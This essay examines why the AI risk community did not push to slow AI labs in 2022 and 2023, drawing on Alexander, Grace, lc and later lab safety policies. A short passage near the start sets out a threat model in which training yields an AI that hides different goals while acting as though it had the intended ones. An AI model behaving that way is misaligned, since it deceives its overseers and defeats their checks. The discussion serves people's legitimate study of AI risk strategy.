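# Why the AI Risk Community Did Not Oppose AI Labs: The Explanations Given in 2022 and 2023

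## The essays and the inaction they set out to explain

The AI risk community is a loose network of researchers, writers, donors and forum members who think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its members had put much of their effort into safety research, especially alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Few had campaigned against the companies building AI or lobbied for laws to hold them back. In 2022 and 2023, several people in and around the community asked why it had done so little to stop or slow these companies. The best-known attempts to explain this came from the blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, and the researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

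Many members of the community were rationalists, part of a movement that grew up around the forum LessWrong and its interest in clear reasoning. Many were effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to do the most good with their money and careers. Early thinkers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The community recruited largely by argument. More than ten years before her essay's success, Grace was interested in aid to poor countries and perhaps sustainability when she ran into people who told her to worry about AI instead.

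Katja Grace gave the basic argument for worrying in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*. A very capable AI will probably have goals, in the sense that it tries to bring particular things about, and those goals will probably be bad by human standards. A very capable agent that pursues bad goals is likely to do enormous damage. One explanation for the bad goals is that designers aim for human values but get them slightly wrong, and even a small error ruins most of what people care about. Another is that training produces a system with quite different goals, which understands its situation well enough to behave as though it had the intended ones. Grace doubts parts of this argument. Systems that learn from many examples pick up subtleties nobody could write down, as face generators do with faces, so they might pick up human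 values too. She still worried, and worrying did not require certainty. Alexander cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from building AI too fast, against 0.0001% per century for an asteroid.

In 2022 the main AI labs, the companies building the most capable systems, were DeepMind (owned by Google), OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI group at Meta, which most writers still called Facebook. The first three had close ties to the people who feared them. Alexander recounts that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had talked of pausing near that point so that the world's best mathematicians could study the systems. OpenAI began with headlines about Elon Musk starting a company to keep AI from destroying the world. Some of its safety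 researchers then left to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, most of it (on Alexander's account) from rationalists and effective altruists who believed its promises about safety. DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the world's biggest safety teams, and Alexander also called them the two biggest companies in capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful.

Alexander describes many people in AI safety as believing that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody did. These beliefs gave them an obvious interest in slowing the labs, which made their inaction odd. They even went to the same parties as people from the labs, as if oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to one fossil fuel community.

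### Four essays in a year

In the spring of 2022 the LessWrong user lc posted "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like". lc argued that people who expect alignment to fail should be trying to get the leading researchers to stop, and compared their position with Israel's towards the Iranian nuclear programme. lc had already tried some persuasion of this kind, and had also got the impression that the idea was taboo. Alexander later cited the post as one of two signs that people in the movement were asking why it did so little.

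Alexander's own "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" is dated 8 August 2022, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a reading of it the next day. He began with what he called the most common question he got on his posts about AI safety, which was why the movement was not more hostile to AI companies. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, and had in mind things like glaring a little at a friend who takes a capabilities job, or agitating for regulation, even clumsy regulation, that would burden the industry. He gave several reasons why most people did neither. Shaming companies would hurt those most capable of shame and pass the lead to firms that cared less about safety. American rules would not bind China. The labs were allies who paid for good safety work. He also found that people who worked on AI policy had no plan, or none they would describe to him, and that some of them thought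 somebody else was working on it.

The essay soon became known as the case against slowing AI, which Alexander disliked. An archive of his site preserves two later notes under the heading *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. In September 2022 he wrote that he had meant the essay as an overview of opinions. In March 2023 he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI and said, "I'm not against it". His reasons are therefore best read as a report on what people around him thought. This disclaimer fits some parts of the essay better than others. He did reach a verdict on whether to turn against the friendly companies, calling the argument for doing so "pretty slim".

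Grace was already answering Alexander by then. Part of an interview she gave to Michaël Trazzi, which Alexander linked to in the September note, was titled "Contra Scott Alexander On Slowing Down AI Progress". Her essay followed on 22 December 2022, on the website of AI Impacts, the research project she runs at MIRI on questions about the future of AI. She had spent months collecting people's reasons for not trying to slow AI and wanted to argue with most of them. She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt was wise, but tentatively guessed that some were. She thought the first-pass answer to "should we try?" should be a strong "probably", and that people should think a good deal before writing off every option. The answer she had met was "of course not", followed by a change of subject.

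The last of the four, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, is a short reply to Alexander from the spring of 2023 (last edited on 6 May). It adds a cause that Alexander had left out. According to the reply, safety researchers and capabilities researchers both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that the best tool for building one is AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They differ mainly on how hard AGI will be to align. Outsiders dispute every part of the shared belief, including whether humanity should have long-term goals at all. If the reply is right, much of the community was never a natural opponent of the labs, because it also wanted AGI to be built, only more carefully.

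### What was missing

Grace used "slowing AI" to mean any of three things. The first is slower AI progress overall, as would happen if funding fell. The second is a shift of effort away from work that leads more directly to risky results, for instance if researchers and investors grew wary of very large models and moved to other projects. The third is a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which might mean never building an inherently dangerous system. A rule that only requires proof of safety before a particular step therefore counts as slowing AI, even if its supporters do not want slowness for its own sake.

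Most of the actions she listed under this definition are fairly dull. Concerned people could try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to stop advancing AI, and if that failed, negotiate with them, pay them or criticise them publicly. They could help worried researchers organise. Labs could agree in advance on what to do in well-defined situations, including when to pause. Governments could restrict the supply of computing power. Journals could verify a result and announce that it exists without publishing the details, much as Leó Szilárd and other physicists arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

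The gap Grace described is narrower than her opening pages suggest. She acknowledged that people already gave a lot of thought to not speeding AI up, and that they discussed "differential progress", which is roughly the second item in her definition. They also planned to coordinate on slowing down later, such as when a lab was about to deploy a dangerous system. But she thought hardly anybody considered working actively to slow AI now, and hardly anybody aimed to slow it under that name. People seemed to wince at the phrase and to consider only examples that came under some other heading, though she added that this last point was perhaps unfair.

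She also warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a big community, and that things might look different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley. That caveat deserves some weight because Alexander described a growing field of AI policy whose members had "lots of reasons to be tight-lipped", giving the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford as an example. Work to slow AI could have gone on in that field without either writer hearing of it. But when Alexander asked such people directly what the plan was, he learned very little.

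Their accounts also differ on what the inaction looked like. Grace found that people dismissed the idea of slowing AI. Alexander said in a March 2023 note that every few weeks somebody wrote an essay saying that people should try to slow AI, with no specifics, and "everyone agreed with them, and nothing got done". Both may be accurate about different circles, but they call for different explanations. Arguments against slowing AI can explain why someone rejects the idea, but they do much less to explain why someone accepts it and goes back to other work.

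### Unequal standards of ambition

Grace opens with an imagined conversation that has become the best-known part of her essay. Some people say that AI might kill everyone, and that the answer is to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness first. Others say this sounds extremely ambitious. The first group agrees, but says that the problem is important and that they are very clever, so it could work. After a decade and a half of work, they give up. The others ask whether it might be worth trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI. The first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that while they may be arrogant enough to try to build a god, they are not delusional.

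The joke reflects the view Grace says she holds most strongly, which is that people should not apply such different standards to technical alignment and to slowing AI. They took the enormous difficulty of alignment as a reason to work very hard on it, but took difficulties in slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She writes that if Yudkowsky had treated alignment that way in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up, and there would be no AI safety community. Months earlier, when Alexander told people in AI policy that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than the alignment problem, and he conceded the point.

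A fair reply is that a small group of talented people can do alignment research on their own, without anyone's permission, and publish partial results that others build on. Slowing AI depends on what companies, legislators and foreign governments choose to do, so a movement of clever introverts could reasonably judge itself better at alignment research. But making that judgement requires comparing the two, and Grace says people skipped the comparison. The reply also doesn't apply to the many people outside the community who had a stake in the outcome and could have worked on slowing AI.

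### Reasons and motives

Grace sorted the reasons she had heard into two groups. The first contains arguments that trying to slow AI would fail or do harm, which a person could defend in public. The second contains motives she described as "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly". These are feelings, loyalties and habits of thought that might keep someone from acting without being raised as an argument. The table follows her grouping and records which writers name each item. The last two rows come from the other writers and fit neither group well.

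| Explanation | Kind | Who names it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the careful labs, or the United States, lets less careful builders win | Stated reason | Alexander, Grace |
| Worldwide agreement is too hard, above all with China | Stated reason | Alexander, Grace |
| The labs are valuable friends, and opposing them would be a betrayal | Stated reason | Alexander, Grace |
| Other AI researchers would turn against safety work | Stated reason | Alexander, Grace |
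| Delay would buy only a few years | Stated reason | Grace |
| Too many people would need convincing | Stated reason | Grace |
| Humanity cannot do without powerful AI for ever | Stated reason | Grace |
| Faster progress now is safer | Stated reason | Grace |
| Capabilities jobs teach useful skills and give influence inside the labs | Stated reason | Grace |
| Advanced AI would reduce other extinction risks by more than it adds | Stated reason | Grace |
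| Regulators do not understand advanced AI | Stated reason | Grace |
| Hope of living to enjoy what AI might bring, such as much longer life | Motive | Grace |
| Discomfort at seeming to side with Luddites | Motive | Grace |
| Fascination with building minds | Motive | Grace |
| Dislike of obstructing other people's projects | Motive | Grace |
| A mental picture of sabotage or terrorism | Motive | Grace |
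| A habit of treating any limited effect as no effect | Motive | Grace |
| An assumption that restraining a technology is unheard of | Motive | Grace |
| Something like a taboo on the subject | Motive | lc, Grace |
| Nobody has a plan to join | Circumstance | Alexander |
| A shared belief that AGI is the way to a technological utopia | Outlook | AI Impacts |

The sorting matters because an argument can be sound without having influenced what people did. If pressure on OpenAI would have given Meta the lead, that would justify leaving OpenAI alone. But it would explain why a given person did so only if that person believed it and would have acted differently without that belief. Someone who disliked quarrelling with friends could have behaved the same way and picked up the argument later. Conversely, an unflattering motive behind a view does not refute it, and a person who kept quiet out of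 shyness may have been right to do so.

Some explanations contain both an argument and a motive. When Grace restates Alexander's point about friendship, she says that good relations with the labs are strategically valuable, which is an argument, and also lovely for their own sake, which is a motive. A person might offer the argument while acting on the motive, perhaps without noticing.

One way to tell whether a stated objection is the real one is to answer it and see whether the person changes their mind. Grace describes inviting a friend to the beach. The friend has a package coming, it might be windy, and a jacket needs washing. By the time you have dealt with all of these, it is nearly dinner time, and you may conclude that the package was never the obstacle. She thought conversations about slowing AI often went like this, with people looking for grounds to dismiss the idea, though she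 allowed that the cause might be a general can't-do attitude rather than a settled wish not to act. But when she argued with people in person, they tended to move towards her view, which is some evidence that their stated reasons were at least partly their real ones. She does not report whether any of them then acted differently.

None of the four writers counted how many people had each motive. Grace listed motives that had "come up at least once" in conversation or that seemed to her to be going on, and Alexander relied on the same sort of evidence. This is enough to show that an explanation was circulating among people well placed to hear it, but not how many people it influenced or how strongly. Grace was not sure that her two lists together fully accounted for the neglect.

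## Keeping the AI companies as friends

Friendship with the labs was both an argument for not opposing them and a motive. To show how strange this friendship was, Alexander imagined Exxon, Shell, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club all thinking of themselves as one fossil fuel community. The oil companies would handle "fossil fuel capabilities" and the campaigners "fossil fuel safety", they would see each other at parties, and Greta Thunberg might one day tire of protesting and become a coal baron. Similar career moves were fairly normal in AI. Safety researchers had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and when someone took a capabilities job, their friends in safety tended to get excited about the new project.

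Alexander also guessed that people inside the labs would defend this by saying that building AI and aligning it could be complementary, like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. He called that superficially plausible. The argument suits someone who thinks alignment is a hard engineering problem that the builders will probably solve along the way. People who thought that nobody knew how to solve it, and that the first serious failure could kill everyone, needed another reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

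### What hostility might cost

Alexander described the relationship as a sort of alliance, and asked whether to keep it or turn against the companies "when they least expect". His case for keeping it started with the labs' safety teams. He thought these teams did good work and were well funded because the companies liked AI safety. The companies also gave them the latest models, which are the ones the community worries about most. People outside a company can study only what it chooses to release. If the community declared war on the companies, they might withdraw the funding and the access.

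He also worried about alienating AI researchers outside these companies. Safety research needs recruits, and most potential recruits were undergraduates, graduate students, academics and contributors to open-source projects. He thought that in 2022 they were neutral to positive about safety and generally liked AI research. If the community tried as hard as it could to prevent that research, they might come to see the community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. Safety people could probably still win over a few of them, but with more difficulty.

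Finally, the companies might help. Alexander knew of one team trying to get everyone to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. The companies could also help draft regulation, which might suit them if it kept smaller competitors out. If Hassabis did slow DeepMind down as it neared superintelligence, other friendly companies might join him.

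Together, these arguments made a good case for patience, even for someone who had no idea whether opposition would work. The community already had safety teams at the labs, access to the companies, and a say in their discussions, while nobody could say what a campaign against them would achieve. The community could still turn hostile later, but it could hardly regain its old position after campaigning against the labs for three years.

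But the hope of joint action is hard to reconcile with the rest of this explanation. A shared rule on publication, or an agreement about when to pause, would slow AI in Grace's sense. The companies' goodwill should have made such agreements easier to get, so a wish to keep that goodwill can't explain why people neglected them. Similarly, one reader who answered Grace argued that labs could show much more restraint, in how safely they deployed a system or in agreeing on best practices, without significantly harming their own interests. Fear of losing friends explains the lack of protests and hostile lobbying much better than it explains the lack of talks about a pause.

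### Would researchers turn hostile?

Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who argued that trying to slow AI research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought it would be "massively counterproductive", since AI researchers would come to see safety people as enemies, weirdos or Luddites. Grace notes that Yudkowsky similarly worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs.

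The claim that regulation would fail looks too confident. Governments do restrain useful and popular technologies. Grace points out that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander thought the EU's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. These examples show that a technology can be regulated even if it promises jobs and cures, but not that a small group of researchers and bloggers could have brought about a similar law on AI in 2022.

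These examples do not refute the prediction that a campaign would make enemies. A successful campaign would probably annoy AI researchers more than a failed one, since it would hinder their work. But their annoyance would also matter less. The community needed the labs' goodwill because it had no power to make them do anything. A law could require safety testing, or access to models for outside researchers, whether or not the companies liked the people who had asked for it. Byrnes's objection therefore depends heavily on the campaign failing, in which case the community would have lost its friends and got nothing in return.

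The top comment under lc's post, apparently also by Byrnes, described how the damage would happen. Someone tells a capabilities researcher, more or less, that he is hastening the apocalypse, and he tells them to leave him alone. When someone else later makes a better argument, he thinks he has already heard it and doesn't listen. The commenter wanted safety people to treat capabilities researchers as future allies and win them over gently. This advice is mostly about manners, and a person could follow it while still asking researchers to stop.

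lc had tried something close to that with EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that builds large language models and releases them to the public. Many of its members already accepted the worries about AGI. lc went into the alignment channel of their chat server, argued that their work was using up time that the world needed, and had a polite dispute with several of them for about an hour. Some conceded that a blog post about one of their techniques had been a bad idea, and that they might have an unhealthy interest in publishing exciting work. Soon afterwards the group did some things it had already hinted at, such as trying to use its models for alignment research. lc thought the conversation had helped, but wasn't sure.

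The argument doesn't seem to have made any enemies. But another commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not think like EleutherAI's members, and that telling them they were speeding up everyone's death would go badly. lc accepted that outreach to them would need to be tailored. One friendly argument with people who shared the worry is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, which was about regulation and AI researchers in general. Better evidence became available only after some people publicly opposed the companies.

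### An industry without climatologists

Another commenter on lc's post, apparently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a more careful argument for not provoking the industry. He had argued for years against trying to get researchers to stop. He pointed out that governments and companies have found it very hard to limit fossil fuel emissions, even though climatologists agree almost unanimously about the long-term harm. He thought the situation with AGI was like a world without a separate field of climatology, where the only acknowledged experts on the effects of fossil fuels were petroleum engineers and oil executives, because anyone who wanted an expert opinion on AGI's dangers would have to ask the people building it.

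He thought the community could try to create a separate field of AI risk studies, but that convincing people in the industry would be better still, because it would then be in a stronger position than climate campaigners are. To convince the industry, he argued, the community had to avoid antagonising it, and so should not call for bans, "at least not yet".

Another participant in the discussion extended the idea to governments. In a crisis, ministers turn to designated experts and will accept drastic advice from them, as many did over Covid lockdowns. They might be less likely to trust people who had spent the previous years causing trouble with grassroots campaigns. The participant wasn't sure this was true.

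The climatology argument exaggerates how many of the experts worked in the industry. Alexander's list of potential recruits includes many academics and students who had no job at a lab. They liked AI research, but a professor can call a system dangerous without contradicting an employer. The argument also depends on persuading people who earn their living by building AI. If petroleum engineers had been the only experts on climate, it is hard to believe that friendliness alone would have persuaded them.

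The commenter himself gave up the argument for other reasons. He thought time was running out, because his median forecast for AGI (the date by which he thought it had an even chance of arriving) had moved from about 2040 to about 2030. He had also assumed that a ban or slowdown would get easier as AGI came closer, because compelling demonstrations and "warning shots" (accidents bad enough to alarm people but not to end everything) would alert people to the danger, but he came to doubt this.

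The case for keeping quiet in 2022 depended on both beliefs. Keeping quiet makes sense if it builds influence that somebody will use later, which requires enough years for the influence to grow and a moment when using it becomes easier. Otherwise, keeping quiet has a downside and no obvious benefit. He still wanted the opposition to come from a well-coordinated group after a lot of planning, not from individuals acting alone. He was worried about the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take a drastic step on their own and the one who most overrates it is likely to go ahead.

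His conclusion changed when his premises did, which suggests that the argument, more than affection for the labs, had kept him from supporting opposition. This is the test that Grace's beach story suggests, in which you answer an objection and see whether the person changes their mind. He is only one person, and probably more reflective than most. If he was Kokotajlo, he has since moved further in the same direction. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Kokotajlo sets out principles for a president who wants a deal with China in 2028 or 2029, and the first is to buy time. He now wants the United States to regulate at home before it invites China to do the same.

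### Whether pressure is betrayal

Alexander discussed this under the heading "Cooperate / Defect?", which refers to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. In it, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. To defect is to break a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain, so the word implies that a community calling for slower AI would be cheating people who had kept their side of a bargain.

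Grace disagreed with this view, partly because she thought caution would be in many researchers' own interests. They presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many of them agree that AI is a serious extinction risk. In her recent survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 5 to 10%.

Grace mentions writing to about a thousand researchers in Asia and hearing back from perhaps a hundred. If that was for the survey, and the response was similar elsewhere, the people who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject. Researchers could also accept a 5% risk and still want to go ahead. One reader replied to Grace that the surveyed researchers thought great gains from AI much more likely than catastrophe, that most AI companies devoted almost no resources to the danger, and that even at the few with larger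 safety efforts, the staff with the most power were extremely keen to race to the front. Many researchers would not have seen a slowdown as a favour. Grace's partial answer is that people often accept the argument before they change what they do, and that it isn't hard to help them organise.

She also replied that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so demanding more caution takes away nothing that belonged to them. She found it odd to call it cooperation when safety people were afraid even to state their interests and capabilities people's part was to go ahead and build dangerous AI. If this happened because one side had more power, she thought, people should say "we might get punished" rather than "we shouldn't defect". She thought that if any choice here deserves to be called defection, it is building machines that will plausibly destroy the world, or standing by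 while others do.

The wording affects what people do next. "We might get punished" is a prediction, so people can ask how likely the punishment is, how much it would hurt, and whether a slower industry would be worth it. They can also look for ways to apply pressure that provoke less of it. Calling the pressure "defection" discourages such questions, because decent people don't cheat their friends even when they would gain from it. But nearly everything on Alexander's list was already a prediction: the companies might withdraw their support, and students might turn against safety work. Grace's reply removes the moral objection but not these practical ones.

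Grace is also a little unfair about the bargain with the companies. On Alexander's account, they had contributed money, jobs, early access to models and a willingness to listen. Someone inside a lab who had spent years arguing for its safety budget could reasonably feel let down by friends who then lobbied against the lab. That is a good reason to warn such people in advance and argue in the open, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about a risk of extinction. Grace concedes that it would be more complicated if the researchers were confident that their work was safe and she merely disagreed. But when the median researcher gives those odds, she doubts that any responsible person could be so confident.

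She also worried that talk of betrayal could help create the feeling of it. If you described every evening with your friends as cheating on your partner, your partner might reasonably start to resent the evenings. In the same way, researchers who hear safety people call regulation a defection may come to see it as one. This seems plausible for researchers who had no strong opinion, but a researcher whose project had just come into conflict with a new rule would probably be angry whatever anyone called it.

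### Who else could have done it

Even if Grace were wrong about all of this and pushing for slower AI would betray the labs, only the AI risk community would be betraying them. Everyone else also has an interest in surviving, and most people had no obligation to DeepMind.

Grace said she had long been irritated by talk about what "we" should do. She thought people generally meant the AI safety community, the United States, themselves, or themselves and their readers. If that group had no good options, they concluded that there were none. She called it a huge oversight to give up on slowing AI at all because the safety community was badly placed to attempt it.

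Alexander had named some possible outsiders in the same essay: campaigners for algorithmic fairness, conservatives who distrust technology, trade unions, and civil libertarians who oppose surveillance. One reader of Grace's essay doubted that such groups would be effective, because people who think AI takeover is nonsense will ask for something like the EU's privacy rules and have no reason to ask for a limit on the size of models. Another reader thought that privacy campaigners who took their own claims seriously would try to ban training on data that people produce, which would badly hurt the labs. In either case, these groups would slow the dangerous work only where it overlapped with what they already opposed.

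Grace writes that if anyone in the world has a strategy, and you can talk, you probably have one too, since you can take the idea to someone better placed. But a lab might blame safety people almost as much for persuading a trade union to lobby against it as for lobbying against it themselves. Opposition from outsiders does the least damage to the friendship when they get involved for their own reasons, but the community then has the least say in what they ask for.

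Even so, her point greatly weakens friendship as a justification. Friendship might excuse a particular researcher with friends at OpenAI from joining a campaign, but it could not justify the fact that nobody tried. It is more plausible as an explanation, because in 2022 many of the people who had thought longest about extinction from AI were friendly with the labs, and outsiders would probably have had to learn about the danger from them.

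### How far the comparison with oil goes

Alexander's picture is funny partly because he chose Greenpeace. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a short reply to his essay, divides environmentalists into three groups. De-growth environmentalists want less economic activity. Alternative energy environmentalists want abundant energy from other sources, such as solar or nuclear power. Clean fossil fuel environmentalists expect coal, oil and gas to remain important, and work on problems such as cutting sulphur emissions and building pipelines that spill less. It would not be surprising if people who worked on pipeline safety went to the industry's parties, or if one of them later founded a fracking company.

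The reply groups AI safety researchers with the pipeline people because both expect the technology to be central to the future. Its author wanted more of an equivalent to alternative energy, meaning people who care about long-term progress, for example against disease, and would consider working on such problems directly before building AGI to solve them.

This largely explains the parties. But many of the people Alexander was describing thought that a failure could end the world, which is far worse than the spills a pipeline engineer worries about, so they should have been less relaxed about where their friends worked. Some effective altruists came to agree. After ChatGPT appeared, one reply to a later Alexander piece that Akash had shared on the Effective Altruism Forum urged effective altruists to set aside "our all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat OpenAI, DeepMind and similar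 companies as the real danger.

Climatologists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but AI safety researchers need a lab's permission to study its newest models, which is a reason to stay friends with the labs.

On the other hand, AI may have been easier to oppose than fossil fuels because the world depended on it less. A commenter on the reply opposed de-growth because people already rely so heavily on energy that billions would die without it. With AI, the commenter thought, the world was much closer to the start of the industrial revolution, when it could still have planned to use fossil fuels briefly and move on. Someone who responded to Grace similarly contrasted fossil fuels, which are slow and costly to replace across the economy, with genetically modified crops, which governments could restrict without major immediate costs because they were new. AI in 2022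 was more like the crops. If so, the long struggle over oil was a poor guide to what opposition to the labs could achieve, though opposition gets harder as more of the economy comes to rely on AI.

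## Hoping to change the companies from inside

Having a friend at an AI lab gives someone a little influence over it, and working there might give them a lot more. By 2022 many people who feared AI had taken jobs at the labs, and a few had started labs themselves. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that alignment people not only fail to fight AI companies but "keep creating them and leading investment in them".

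This hope would have kept people quiet. One participant in a LessWrong argument about holding back observed that someone who builds AGI on weekdays and campaigns against it at weekends can look like a hypocrite. People outside the labs could also worry a little less, because careful people already seemed to be working on the problem inside them, where it mattered.

The hope of changing the companies from inside combines three claims that people often treat as one: that capabilities work trains people for safety research, that careful insiders can steer a company, and that careless people will take over if the careful ones leave. A person can believe one without the others. For example, someone might take a job at OpenAI for the training, expect to have no influence, and leave after three years.

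### Learning the trade

Someone studying whether a large model deceives its users needs to know how engineers train such models, what tends to go wrong, and how to run experiments across many chips. In 2022, few places outside the labs could teach this. Grace had heard people use this argument against slowing AI, saying that people should not avoid capabilities research, because it teaches them so much on the way to alignment.

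Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had been building more capable models since 2023, later defended a related view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception, he argued, so slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. If he is right, somebody had to build better models before anyone could learn to make them safe, and a careful person could help with a clear conscience.

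A safety researcher commenting on Astral Codex Ten in early 2023 rejected an earlier version of this argument. The researcher wrote that there had been plenty to study even five years before, since nobody yet understood the insides of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, or of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go.

Both of them have a point. Amodei wants to study models that cheat and deceive, and an image classifier does neither. But his argument supports having access to advanced models, which is different from helping to make the next one. The training argument stops applying after a few years, once a person has learned the trade, so it can't explain why people stayed. Grace thought it could go either way and did not claim a decisive analysis. It would help to know how many people moved from capabilities to safety and how many meant to and never did, but none of these writers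 had counted.

### Influence over decisions

Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown. If so, one obvious way to convince them is to work alongside them at the labs.

Amodei gave a fuller version of the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says the risks of AI depend on how people build it, so a careful company can lower the risk from its own models and, through what he calls a "Race to the Top", from everyone else's. The company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its responsible practices attract good staff, which puts pressure on competitors to copy those practices. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more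 interested in the practice.

Amodei admits a tension: a company can do more to raise its competitors' standards if it leads the field, but leading also speeds the field up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore runs two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and draws others into both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and because Amodei concedes that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company in second place. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates name a responsible practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

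Grace doubted that kinder executives would help, because if the usual argument for AI risk is right, the same machine would have the same result whoever switched it on. She also suspected that people overrate the benefit of having someone who shares their values do a given job.

The strength of this doubt depends on how much careful developers can change the machine. If alignment is mostly a matter of good engineering and enough testing, as Amodei believes, it matters a great deal who does the engineering, but good intentions add little if nobody knows how to do it. Grace qualified her point with "so long as they still turn the machines on", however, and a careful person in charge could decline to switch the machine on, or at least delay it. The best test of the hope is therefore whether insiders ever got a company to wait.

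Grace did not think the doubt settled the matter. She wrote that the world is messier than such models and that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try". She thus conceded that the chance of influence was worth something even on her own gloomy assumptions. But her position is easier to accept if the person gives up money or a career for that chance than if they speed up the dangerous work to get it.

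### If the careful people leave

A commenter under lc's post made the best case for staying, arguing that nobody will persuade everyone to leave AI research, and that an argument about extinction will mostly persuade those who were already worried. Suppose a lab has a hundred researchers, twenty of them worried, and a campaign persuades ten of those to quit. The lab shrinks by a tenth, but the worried share of its researchers falls from 20% to 11%. Alexander applied the same reasoning to whole companies, fearing that less careful rivals would take the lead. A commenter on his blog asked whether, if there is going to be a full-on crash towards AGI, at least one of the organisations involved shouldn't be friendly to alignment.

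lc replied that nobody would refuse to persuade Iranian nuclear scientists to quit on the grounds that they might be a check on their more radical colleagues. Researchers at DeepMind who put their names to capabilities papers were probably not checking anyone. lc did not want to drive out people who were really working on alignment there, and thought that those who came to share the worry but kept their jobs could still push their employers towards safety.

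I would add, in lc's favour, that departures also slow a lab down and tell the public something.

The argument for staying is also hard to reconcile with the argument about influence. An employee's main power over a company is the threat to leave, and somebody who will stay whatever happens, for fear of who might replace them, gives up that power. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strong the threat can be. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees who disagreed with the directors about Altman had more influence than the directors did, even though the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is about as much influence as anyone can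 have from inside.

### Promises and departures, 2023 to early 2026

In 2023 the labs began publishing rules for themselves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models by how dangerous they were and promised to pause training more powerful ones if it could not meet the safety requirements for them. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it would stop developing a model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

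A promise to halt until a system is safe counts as slowing AI in Grace's sense, so these policies were the best evidence that insiders could slow AI when campaigners were not trying to. People who worried about extinction helped to write them. But outside pressure was building in the same months, because ChatGPT had alarmed politicians, and the British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The insiders' influence probably explains the content of the policies better than their timing.

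Several safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022, had left in April, and wrote on LessWrong that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the companies to let staff voice concerns about risk without retaliation.

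The people who left had tried to steer OpenAI, and by their own account they had failed. That is strong evidence about OpenAI in 2024, though slightly biased, since insiders who get their way tend to stay and not talk about it. Leike had not given up on inside work altogether, because he went to Anthropic. The departures could also have tested the fear that careless people take over when careful ones leave, but the result is hard to interpret. OpenAI did loosen its rules the next year, but competition explains that at least as well as the loss of staff does.

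In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, as Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, describes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). She thinks the reason is that whenever a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers, so no company wants to slow down first even if all of them would like to.

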